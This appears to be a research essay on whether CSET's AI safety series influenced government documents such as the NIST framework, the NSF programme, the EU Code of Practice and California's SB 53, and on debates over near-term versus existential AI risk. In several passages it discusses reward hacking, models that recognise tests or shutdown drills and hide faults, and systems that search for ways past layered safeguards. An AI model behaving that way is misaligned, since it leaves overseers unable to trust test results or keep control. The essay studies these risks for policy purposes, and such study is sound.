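overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − f) + f/s]

If 80 percent of the work went 100 times faster, research as a whole would go only about 4.8 times faster, and no further speedup of that 80 percent could make research more than 5 times faster. People would remain closely involved because they would be doing the remaining 20 percent, the slow part. Those who expected an explosion replied that AI would soon learn to do that part too.

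Toner and colleagues found that new evidence may not settle the argument. When a model struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, one side sees a basic limit and the other sees poor software that somebody will soon fix. When AI takes over more tasks, one side sees acceleration and the other points out that those tasks were the easiest to define and check. This matters for policy because officials usually wait for experts to agree, and these experts could keep disagreeing until the outcome was obvious.

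Even full automation of AI research might not change the outside world immediately. A system excellent at writing code and running AI experiments may need a lot of new data before it can do much in medicine or manufacturing, and some discoveries require slow experiments done in sequence. Such a delay would give governments time to act, provided they knew what was happening inside AI companies.

Much of the evidence that companies already use AI in their research was anecdotal, but it was stronger than the evidence about where this would lead. One machine-learning researcher said that on well-chosen tasks, models did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of a leading company had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models. Each environment needs some way of scoring the model, and Anthropic's experiment with flawed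 programming tests shows how much harm a bad scoring method can do. If 1 percent of the thousand environments had exploitable scoring, somebody would have to find about ten faulty objectives.

Competition gives companies a reason to continue even if they dislike the effects. Toner had made a similar argument to Harris about countries, which might rush unreliable military AI into service for fear that a rival would do so first. The danger in her 2021 example was that the systems would break, but in 2026 it also included systems that worked very well and that nobody could fully oversee.

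CSET wanted companies to publish better indicators, such as how much they spend on AI-designed experiments and how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones. Standard tests would be less useful in the last stages of automating AI research. Toner and colleagues knew of no test that measured whether AI could come up with research ideas or direct a whole research programme, and they warned that there might be little data on these abilities until shortly before full automation. Toner discussed the subject in TIME in August 2026, according to CSET's *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (2026).

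## Which ideas reached government documents

CSET wrote its series for policymakers, but there are no confirmed citations of the five papers in government reports, congressional research, hearings, standards or the publications of international bodies. This doesn't prove that nobody in government used the series, because footnotes are hard to search and officials can learn from a paper without citing it. The wording of official documents is another way to check for influence, because CSET used "specification" in a sense that few other writers did.

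### Who took notice

One confirmed press article covered the series. It discussed the specification paper and appeared in EE Times, a trade publication for electronics engineers, according to a CSET notice. Ecosyste.ms' *Awesome Machine Learning Interpretability*, a reading list for practitioners, includes the overview along with several other CSET publications. A briefing for Congress does cite a CSET explainer in a footnote, but it is a different one, on generative AI and large language models.

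Arnold and Toner's July 2021 brief on AI accidents attracted more attention. EE Times covered it too, according to another CSET notice, and CSET's *AI in Automotive* links to a second EE Times article. In *How AI Could Go Disastrously Wrong*, a column for National Defense magazine, Tadjdeh retold the story of the missile defence system that mistakes glare for an attack and repeated the three categories. She took the categories from the accidents brief, so her account of assurance included being able to control a system, which the overview had left out. Toner told her that robustness was a top concern for the military.

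*AI Accidents Framework from the Georgetown University CSET* (2021), published on OODA Loop, a news site for security professionals, explained reward hacking using Joshua, the computer in the film *WarGames* that keeps moving towards nuclear war. That comparison is closer to misalignment risk than anything in the specification paper, because the people in the film can't make Joshua stop. Journalists evidently found invented accidents easier to retell than definitions. The categories reached defence and engineering readers through these articles, but the articles aren't evidence that any official acted on them.

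### The request to add specification

CSET also took its ideas directly to the government. In 2021 NIST, the US standards agency, began work on a voluntary framework for managing AI risks and invited suggestions. In *Comments from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2021), due that August, CSET asked NIST to add specification to its list of characteristics of trustworthy AI and said the draft already captured robustness and assurance well. CSET credited these categories to DeepMind and did not mention Rudner and Toner's series, although three of the papers had been out for five months.

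In the same comments, CSET warned NIST not to assume that every AI system has one narrow use, because companies could build many products on a single "foundation model". Four months later, Rudner and Toner predicted that machine learning would be suited only to narrow settings. If they shared CSET's view, they probably meant that wider use would be unsafe, not that it wouldn't happen.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) lists seven characteristics:

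- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

Robustness comes under the first of these, but specification is missing. CSET did not mention specification in either set of its comments. In April, CSET (2022) asked for clearer definitions and more documentation, among other things. That September, CSET (2022) listed the suggestions it was pleased to see in the second draft.

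NIST followed some of CSET's other advice. In September 2022 CSET proposed adding that human bias also concerns how people think about an AI system's purpose and function, and the final framework contains nearly those words. CSET's proposed sentence on AI systems needing more frequent maintenance appears almost unchanged in an appendix. NIST's *Comments on the 2nd Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* lists many organisations besides CSET, so this is a respectable result. These additions are the clearest evidence that CSET influenced a government document, but they are unrelated to the ideas in the series.

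NIST uses "explainable" and "interpretable" in almost the opposite way to CSET. According to CSET, machine-learning researchers call a system explainable if it can give reasons for its outputs, and interpretable if people can understand its internal processes. For NIST, explainability concerns the mechanisms inside a system, and interpretability concerns what an output means and why the system produced it. A company that follows NIST and a researcher who follows CSET could therefore agree that a model must be interpretable but want different things.

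### What NIST covered without the word

NIST's framework addresses part of the problem by telling organisations to establish a system's intended purpose and collect requirements from the people it affects. But a written requirement that a robot must not break mugs has no effect if the robot's training score ignores breakages, a gap that CSET calls a problem of specification. NIST defines an AI system as one that produces outputs "for a given set of objectives", which assumes the objectives are already settled.

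NIST warns that people can game or oversimplify an organisation's measures of risk, but this warning does not cover AI systems that exploit their own reward. In April 2024, a draft NIST guide to generative AI included misaligned or badly specified goals in its description of one risk. The final version, published that July, left them out.

Control fared much better than specification. NIST recommends being able to shut down or modify a system that departs from its intended behaviour, and says development should stop safely if catastrophic risks are present. In its April 2022 comments, CSET asked that organisations demonstrate, as in a fire drill, that they can override and decommission a system, but NIST asked only for plans in the final text. A drill would be a useful test of the off switch on a hospital's drug pump, but weaker evidence about a system that can recognise a drill, because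 that system might behave differently in a real shutdown.

In comments to NIST in September 2022, CSET went beyond its three categories by asking NIST to count AI systems themselves among the "actors" in its framework, because their interactions could create new safety problems. NIST kept a definition limited to organisations and individuals. Andrew Critch, who had defined existential safety as an extreme case of AI safety, helped CSET with other parts of the comments, on energy use and measuring computing power.

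### Words that were already in use

Sources other than CSET can explain why NIST's framework includes robustness. NIST's *Draft Taxonomy of AI Risk* (2021) draws on 2019 principles from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, and on the European Union's 2019 ethics guidelines. Both documents name robustness, and the EU guidelines also name human oversight. Engineers had used the word "robust" for decades before 2019, and NIST took its definition of robustness from an international standard.

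Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018. NSCAI's *The Final Report* came out in March 2021, the same month as CSET's overview, and one chapter covers "robust and reliable AI", testing, human-AI teamwork, leadership and accountability. CSET's series can't have inspired that chapter, because one with the same title was already in NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021), from January. The commission doesn't list specification or misaligned aims among the chapter's topics.

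Ideas may have passed between CSET and the commission through people such as Jason Matheny, who was CSET's first director and one of the fifteen commissioners. But the commission had its own reason to care about reliability. According to NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, if AI systems often fail to work as designed, leaders won't adopt them, operators won't use them and Congress won't fund them. The commission wanted systems reliable enough for the armed forces to use, while CSET wanted officials to keep unreliable systems away from dangerous jobs.

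The phrase "justified confidence" also has an older source. An international software standard defines assurance as grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be met. In 2023, after the commission had finished, a National Academies report on testing AI for the US military discussed justified confidence, AI assurance and trust as ways to win over a system's users. In this tradition assurance means evidence, so an official who knew the word from defence procurement would have expected test results, while CSET used it to mean that operators could understand the system.

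How much a word reveals about influence depends on how common it is. If a reader of CSET's papers would use the word with probability r, and anyone else with probability o, then finding it turns an even chance that the drafter had read CSET into

P(read CSET | word present) = r / (r + o)

A mention of robustness in a government document is almost no evidence of CSET's influence, and the absence of "specification" in CSET's sense is evidence against that influence but doesn't rule it out. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a CSET reader wrote the document. If 95 percent of CSET's readers would mention robustness, and 90 percent of everyone else, finding it raises the chance to only 51 percent. If 40 percent of CSET's readers would use "specification" in CSET's sense, and 2 percent of everyone else, finding it would raise the chance from 50 to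 95 percent, and not finding it lowers the chance to 38 percent.

### The National Science Foundation's programme

In early 2023 the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the basic research at American universities, invited proposals for a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. It planned to award $20 million over two years, in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. In October it announced the first 11 projects, worth $10.9 million.

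The programme's summary closely matches the reliability framing. The NSF observed that testing a system on a fixed set of data reveals little about how it will behave in conditions it has never encountered, which is the problem CSET calls robustness. It asked for ways to monitor systems for hazards and unexpected behaviour and to inspect the internal logic of trained models, both of which are forms of assurance. It also asked researchers to define safety precisely for their system and provide rigorous evidence that the system meets that definition.

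The NSF called that statement a specification, in the engineer's sense of the word. A safety specification for the mug robot might be that its arm never moves within 10 centimetres of a person, and researchers may be able to prove that the robot meets it. CSET, by contrast, was concerned with everything else the designer wants, which nobody has managed to write down. The summary does not mention systems with unintended aims, though a project to detect them could have qualified as work on unexpected behaviour.

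One NSF rule excluded proposals that would make systems safer mainly by making them better at standard tasks. The rule probably came from elsewhere in the field, since CSET's series doesn't distinguish safety work from work on general capabilities. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* had urged researchers in 2022 to keep the two separate, so that safety work wouldn't speed up the development of dangerous systems. The similarities between the NSF programme and CSET's series may owe more to their shared funder, and the researchers it listened to, than to anyone at the NSF reading CSET.

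### How loss of control entered official texts

Language about losing control of AI reached governments quickly in 2023, by a different route. In July, *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, listed evading human control through deception and obfuscation among the dangerous things future models might do. That October, President Biden's executive order on AI used nearly the same words to define the models that most concerned the government. Eric Horvitz, who co-wrote the paper, had been an NSCAI commissioner. Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI at the time, had worked at CSET, so CSET may have contributed through its former staff, an influence that citations would not show. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

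NAIAC's *The Potential Future Risks of AI* (2023), from a committee that advises the president, lists "circumvention of safety measures" as a future risk.

In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the EU warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The EU then copied the phrase into the preamble of its AI Act, which became law in 2024. The European Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, had required high-risk systems to be robust and to have a stop button or something similar, but had not mentioned alignment.

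The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025) is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. It requires signatories with the most capable models to assess four risks, including loss of control, which it defines as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists misalignment, deception, power-seeking and a model's resistance to having its goals changed as possible causes. Elsewhere, the Code includes the reliability framing as one item in a longer list, naming unreliable performance alongside misalignment as something that can make a model dangerous.

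The Code's first draft, from November 2024, already included loss of control. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the groups that wrote the Code while also leading the *International AI Safety Report*, which has a section on loss of control. Marta Ziosi was vice-chair of the group on risk assessment. She was later the first author of *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), and Rudner was one of her 28 co-authors. The paper shows that he was by then working with people who had written the Code, but it came after the Code, so it doesn't show that his introductions for CSET shaped the text.

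California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, gives large developers legal duties that address the same concern. They must publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades the control of its developer or user. They must also report certain incidents to the state, including a loss of control that causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring also counts, if this substantially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Such deception might have to be reported even if it happens on the company's own servers.

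Part of this wording came from SB 1047, a California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill covered severe harm from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it, and SB 53 keeps that idea. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which Dan Hendrycks directs, co-sponsored SB 1047. Hendrycks had written about deceptive and power-seeking systems in the 2021 paper *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, so the California law is easier to trace to that paper than to CSET's series. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach.

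| Document | Robustness | Understanding and control | Specification, in CSET's sense | Misaligned aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSCAI, March 2021 | A topic of its own | Testing, human-AI teamwork and accountability | Not a listed topic | Not a listed topic |
| NIST, January 2023 | Part of "valid and reliable" | Explanations, oversight and shutdown | Not a listed characteristic | Not a listed characteristic |
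| NSF programme, 2023 | Central to the summary | Monitoring and inspection of models | The word has another meaning | Not in the summary |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Unreliable performance is a source of risk | Loss of control is one of four risks | Present as misalignment with human intent | Named |
| California SB 53, 2025 | Not a separate duty | Duties on evading control | Not a separate duty | Covered through evasion and deception |

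The concept of specification did reach governments, but under the name of alignment.

### Reliability after 2025

The older language stayed in use alongside the newer. In June 2025, the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* observed that the federal government's focus seemed to be shifting from safety towards security. The next month, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for research on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness, on the grounds that unpredictable models are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. This is close to what the NSCAI had written four years earlier, except that the plan added control. Researchers use "AI control" for methods that keep a system safe even if it is misaligned, so an agency could fund work on misalignment under the plan, though the plan's stated reason would not require it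 to.

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) is the fullest recent treatment of AI safety as engineering. It draws on the engineering of aircraft, cars and nuclear reactors. Safety here means keeping risk, the frequency and severity of harm combined, below a level that society will tolerate. In 2022 the risk of a fatal accident on a commercial jet was 0.11 per million flights, so a person who took one flight a day would on average fly for about 25,000 years before being in a fatal accident. Engineers get risk this low by listing the hazards, adding safeguards and testing the system in conditions like those it will operate in.

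The committee also discusses harm that occurs without a malfunction. A standard for cars covers systems that work as their designers intended but enter a situation they can't handle, such as a working camera in fog too thick to see through. This resembles Rudner and Toner's account of robustness. In a later chapter, the National Academies describe NIST's framework as progress and conclude that machine learning in dangerous settings still needs new standards, regulations and ways of testing.

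Redundant safeguards work best when the hazards don't react to them. If a machine has two independent safeguards and each misses one fault in 100, both will miss the same fault about once in 10,000 times. This is why engineers put radar beside a camera. But if the machine contains a system that looks for ways around safeguards, and finding a way past one gives it an even chance of getting past the other, both will fail once in 200 times. That is 50 times as often, even though neither safeguard is defective.

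## Arguments over presenting AI safety as present-day reliability

Researchers were arguing about whether to focus on present or future AI before CSET published anything on the subject. Nearly all of the arguments are about that general choice rather than Rudner and Toner's papers, although one philosophy paper quotes CSET's definition of AI safety.

### Four things "near-term" can mean

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that people used "near-term" and "long-term" for four different distinctions, all of them matters of degree. A researcher can study current AI or much more advanced AI, its effects now or far in the future, well-understood problems or speculative ones, and problems of every size or only very large ones.

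People who mix these up tend to answer claims the other side didn't make. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni, for example, responded to Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on when such AI would arrive. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the two sides actually disagreed about whether work on the problem today was important and likely to achieve anything.

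CSET's series kept to current systems and well-understood problems, though such problems can be large, as in Arnold and Toner's missile defence story. Current systems may also have effects that last for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone asked whether unfair decisions by today's algorithms could make inequality permanent, and said most of their own research belonged to this neglected area. Misalignment risk differs from all of these mainly in how capable the system is, and capability is where the reliability framing is narrowest.

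### The same faults in stronger systems

Some researchers take what they call the machine-learning approach to safety, studying problems in existing systems that they also expect in advanced AI. If the problems have the same causes in both, an official who understands why a boat in a video game went in circles has learned much of what they need to understand a far more dangerous system with a badly chosen objective.

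Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argued more broadly in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that people worried about the distant future should care about present issues, because the policies, research directions and working relationships that people form now could affect what happens later. People who work on present issues could in turn use the forecasts and contingency plans of those who focus on the long term. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh were arguing for cooperation between these two groups of researchers, and they didn't address which subject an official should learn first.

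*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) proposes that existing AI might make other catastrophes more likely or harder to handle, even if nobody ever builds a misaligned superintelligence. For instance, a government might respond too slowly to a pandemic because AI-generated falsehoods had confused the public. The paper doesn't estimate how likely such scenarios are.

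The best reply is that continuity between present and future systems is an additional assumption, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out in *What Is AI Safety?* that its plausibility varies from case to case. Methods for supervising text-only models may not work on other kinds of model, and interpretability methods may not work beyond the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Safety researchers have compared the problem to planning for cars in the age of horse-drawn carriages. Someone could have invented brakes, stop lights and seat belts, which cars would also need, but they might have spent most of their time on horse manure and would have had no reason to think about exhaust fumes.

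Only some of the lessons in CSET's papers apply to language models. Specification gaming, illustrated with a boat-racing game, also occurs in language models, but the advice to use simpler models did not help a company building a chatbot. Even when the fault is the same, readers have to connect the older example to the newer system themselves.

### Failures that a capable system hides

Operators can see a fragile system fail, but a capable system may have a reason to avoid failing while they are watching. An official who has learned only about fragile systems may therefore draw the wrong conclusion from a good test result.

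Suppose a company trains 1,000 models and discards any that misbehave in tests. Of these, 900 are sound, 90 have faults that the tests reveal and 10 have faults that the tests miss, so the company keeps 910 models, about 1.1 percent of them faulty. The next 1,000 models are more capable and better at recognising tests. Again 900 are sound, but the tests now reveal only 10 faulty models and miss 90, so the company keeps 990 models, about 9.1 percent of them faulty. The test failure rate has fallen from 9 percent to 1 percent, which looks like an improvement in reliability, but the models in use are about eight times as likely to be faulty.

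Harding and Kirk-Giannini report that many researchers doubt whether watching a system's behaviour can give enough assurance as systems become better at pursuing goals on their own. They add that traditional safety engineering has no analogue for harm from autonomous agents. They make these points for another purpose, though, and don't object to teaching officials about reliability.

Some anecdotal evidence suggests that weak systems give people the wrong idea about strong ones. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One said people assume the warnings are only about large language models. Another thought the misconception was that the risk comes from "rogue AI" at all, rather than from slow damage to society.

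García Martínez described a similar difficulty in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* in May 2025. She briefs British legislators for ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence. A parliamentary staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" She found such views fairly common among people who had used chatbots only for simple tasks, and thought they made it harder to convey what more advanced AI might do. A course on AI's mistakes could have the same effect, though she was describing impressions people got from using chatbots, not from reading policy papers.

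The strongest answer to this objection is that explaining a hidden failure requires first explaining how training works. García Martínez recalled in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, her update the following year, that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that no engineer had programmed AI systems to deceive people or resist shutdown. Someone who had read about objective functions and unreadable parameters would be better prepared for that fact. The objection therefore applies most strongly to a course that stops at visible mistakes, as CSET's series did.

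### Present harms for their own sake

Many researchers who study bias, surveillance or automated decisions think a person losing a home because of faulty software is reason enough to act. They don't want that case used to introduce more speculative risks.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei and colleagues, defines an accident as a case where a designer has an objective in mind but the system produces harmful, unexpected results. It sorts accidents by where the technical design process went wrong. Raji and Dobbe took up this definition in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*. They re-examined three of the problems, matching each definition to a real use and looking for difficulties that existing frameworks missed. A definition based on the designer's intentions can miss harm altogether. If a landlord wants software that rejects poor tenants, and the software does so, the result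 is not an accident under this definition. CSET's idea of specification has the same limitation.

Other critics say that talk of extinction distracts from harms that have already happened. *Big bang, low bar*, which replies to them, quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It adds that a week later the *Washington Post* quoted critics who thought such claims sounded "closer to a religion than research". Some of this criticism is aimed at effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has steered money and graduates towards AI risk. Open Philanthropy, CSET's first big funder, has close ties to the movement.

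Open Philanthropy classified its grants to CSET under risks from advanced AI. A critic of its influence might suspect that modest papers about reliability were meant to prepare officials for more speculative worries. But Rudner and Toner never went on to discuss those worries, so the critic has more reason to object to the grants than to the papers.

AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes long-term risks seriously but objects that AGI and superintelligence receive outsized attention while highly capable models already need governing. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, although it did not rule out catastrophe. The same article argues that people in the global South may suffer now from investments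 that wealthy countries justify by their fears about the future.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) responds to the distraction argument by breaking it into steps. Critics say, for example, that talk of extinction has increased hype and investment. The paper asks whether such talk caused the increase, and whether more investment would draw attention away from present harms. It finds a simpler explanation in ChatGPT, which both attracted investment and made more people worry about extinction. This answers the charge of distraction but not Raji and Dobbe's case for studying real harms, which doesn't depend on anyone having been distracted from them.

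### One broad definition

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose a broad definition, under which research belongs to AI safety "just in case it is aimed at preventing or reducing harms" from developing and using AI. This covers harms from both racist chatbots and systems that escape human control. They quote CSET's overview as giving a similar definition, in which AI safety is about finding the causes of unintended behaviour and making systems work safely and reliably.

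They judge a definition by two standards: whether it explains why recognised safety research belongs together, and whether it helps to reduce harm. A definition restricted to future catastrophes does badly on the first, because most technical work applies equally to present systems. Language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because their training text contained both. A definition that makes AI safety a branch of engineering also does badly, because it leaves out philosophical arguments about whether agents have reasons to seek power, for example, and proposals to license large models. A company could follow the engineering methods, call itself safe and ignore the other work.

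CSET's definition is a weaker example than Harding and Kirk-Giannini suggest. "Unintended behavior" leaves out harm from systems that do exactly what their owners want, such as software for making sexual images of real people without their consent. CSET also set aside operator training and other non-technical measures. Its definition is therefore at least as close to the engineering definition Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject as to the one they favor.

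*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review of the research literature by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, also concludes that AI safety is broader than existential risk.

One objection to a broad definition is that work on catastrophes would lose priority. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that it would lose only its automatic priority. Every project would compete on how much harm it was likely to prevent, and they suspect that work on catastrophes would not rank higher than other work. But projects are hard to compare this way when experts disagree about the probabilities. Suppose one project will certainly prevent 100 units of harm, and another has a small chance of preventing a million. If the chance is 1 in 100, the second project prevents 10,000 units on average, a hundred times as much as the first. If it is 1 in 100,000, the second prevents 10 units on average, a tenth as much. Experts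 who disagree that widely will rank the projects in opposite orders, and a committee may choose the one it can check. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that work on existing systems is much easier to assess.

They also conclude that AI companies should not keep separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that political discussions should include experts on both social and catastrophic harms. These changes would help more than a broad definition alone. A broad definition, like the one CSET already had, covers misalignment risk without drawing anyone's attention to it.

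### What alarming headlines do

The distraction argument is a claim about people's attention, so researchers can test it. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

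Some participants saw five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others saw headlines about AI's immediate harms or about its benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how great their impact would be, though not every study used every scale.

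| Rating | Study | Scale | Change after existential-risk headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
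| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. It needs adjusting here because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. At the usual 5 percent threshold, 69 tests would produce about 3.5 false positives (69 × 0.05) even if the headlines had no effect.

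Headlines about extinction made people more worried about extinction. In most cases, ratings of immediate harms rose slightly or stayed about the same, whereas they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms. The exception is a drop of 0.42 in the second study, which narrowly misses the significance threshold after adjustment. The third study, which was larger, didn't reproduce that drop. It found a rise of 0.11 with an unadjusted p-value of 0.45, which implies a margin of error of about 0.29 points, so the true effect there probably lay between −0.18 and +0.40. A drop as large as 0.42 is therefore unlikely, at least among Americans.

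The experiments measure what individuals think after seeing a few headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It discusses them alongside an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. A parliamentary committee, for example, has limited time for hearings even if its members are concerned about all the risks.

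### Briefings that began with extinction

ControlAI took the opposite approach to CSET. Between September 2024 and February 2026, García Martínez gave 140 introductory briefings in Britain, 126 of them to parliamentarians and the rest to their staff. ControlAI asked parliamentarians to support a public statement that mentions the risk of extinction in its first sentence and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. When ControlAI first showed the statement to several MPs and staffers, they said nobody would put their name to the word "extinction", but more than 100 parliamentarians had supported the statement by February 2026.

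lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, put the total at 125 on May 5, 2026. About 48.5 percent of the politicians who had not supported the campaign before a meeting signed the statement. The figures came from ControlAI, and lgonza and a co-writer disclosed that they belong to a group that works with it. Legislators who accept an invitation are also likely to be more receptive than those who ignore it, and the 125 were only about 9 percent of all British parliamentarians, including those in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

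Andrea, in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, says ControlAI's work led to hearings on superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament. Some advocates in Washington have had less success, and found that proposing a ban or pause on superintelligence research quickly ended meetings with congressional staff. A ban or pause is a more drastic request than ControlAI's British statement, so the staff may have been reacting to the proposal rather than to the risk.

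These briefings also included lessons about reliability. García Martínez reminded legislators that engineers have to prove a bridge can bear several times its expected load, and that aircraft makers must satisfy regulators before anyone boards. CSET's overview opens with a similar comparison. García Martínez also explained that engineers do not write an AI system's abilities line by line, and that a system can scheme without being conscious or evil. She showed legislators the well-known signatories of the 2023 statement about extinction because she thought a campaigner had too little authority to make the claim alone. Any of these arguments could have persuaded the legislators.

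García Martínez thought that sexualised deepfakes had also led some parliamentarians to question whether existing law was adequate and to look more deeply into AI. Present harms and existential risk can come up in the same meeting. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) describes a congressional roundtable in April 2026 where members raised fake pornography and leaks of government data through chatbots, in a discussion that "took a turn toward the existential".

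García Martínez quotes an American advocate as saying that a member of Congress they met in February 2025 didn't know large language models are hard to interpret. CSET had published a paper on that problem almost four years earlier.

### The effect nobody has measured

None of this shows whether learning about reliability makes officials more or less concerned about misaligned AI. Hoes and Gilardi came close to testing this, because one of their groups saw only headlines about immediate harms and then rated existential risks as well. Their article plots those ratings but doesn't estimate the effect, though other researchers could calculate it from the public data. That estimate would still describe how members of the public react to news about matters such as bias and misinformation, not how officials react to an explanation of how machine learning fails. ControlAI has no comparison group,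 because it gave no legislators a briefing on reliability that left out extinction.

A survey of this kind could also miss the most important effect, which is that an introduction to "AI safety" may leave people who don't yet worry about AI believing they now know the subject. A headline, by contrast, may displace a worry that someone already has. Asking the newcomers to rate the risk of extinction would change the belief being measured, because they would learn from the question what the introduction left out.

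In a better experiment, researchers would randomly assign officials to read an introduction to reliability, the same introduction with an extra page on loss of control, or nothing. Some weeks later, they would ask the officials to divide a research budget without suggesting any topics. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 40 percent in the share who fund work on control, they would need about 350 officials in each group, or more than 1,000 in total. The US Congress has only 535 voting members, so most participants would have to be staff and civil servants.

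Until somebody runs such a test, the evidence supports only an inference that CSET could probably have included a page on loss of control without making readers care less about reliability, and without putting most of them off. Concern about extinction did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and many legislators who agreed to a meeting were willing to sign a warning about extinction. The inference is more convincing for the uncertainty paper, which came out in the same month as Hoes and Gilardi's last experiment, than for the four papers of 2021. Those appeared before ChatGPT and before the heads of AI companies had signed a statement about extinction, when an official would have had more reason to find the extra page strange.
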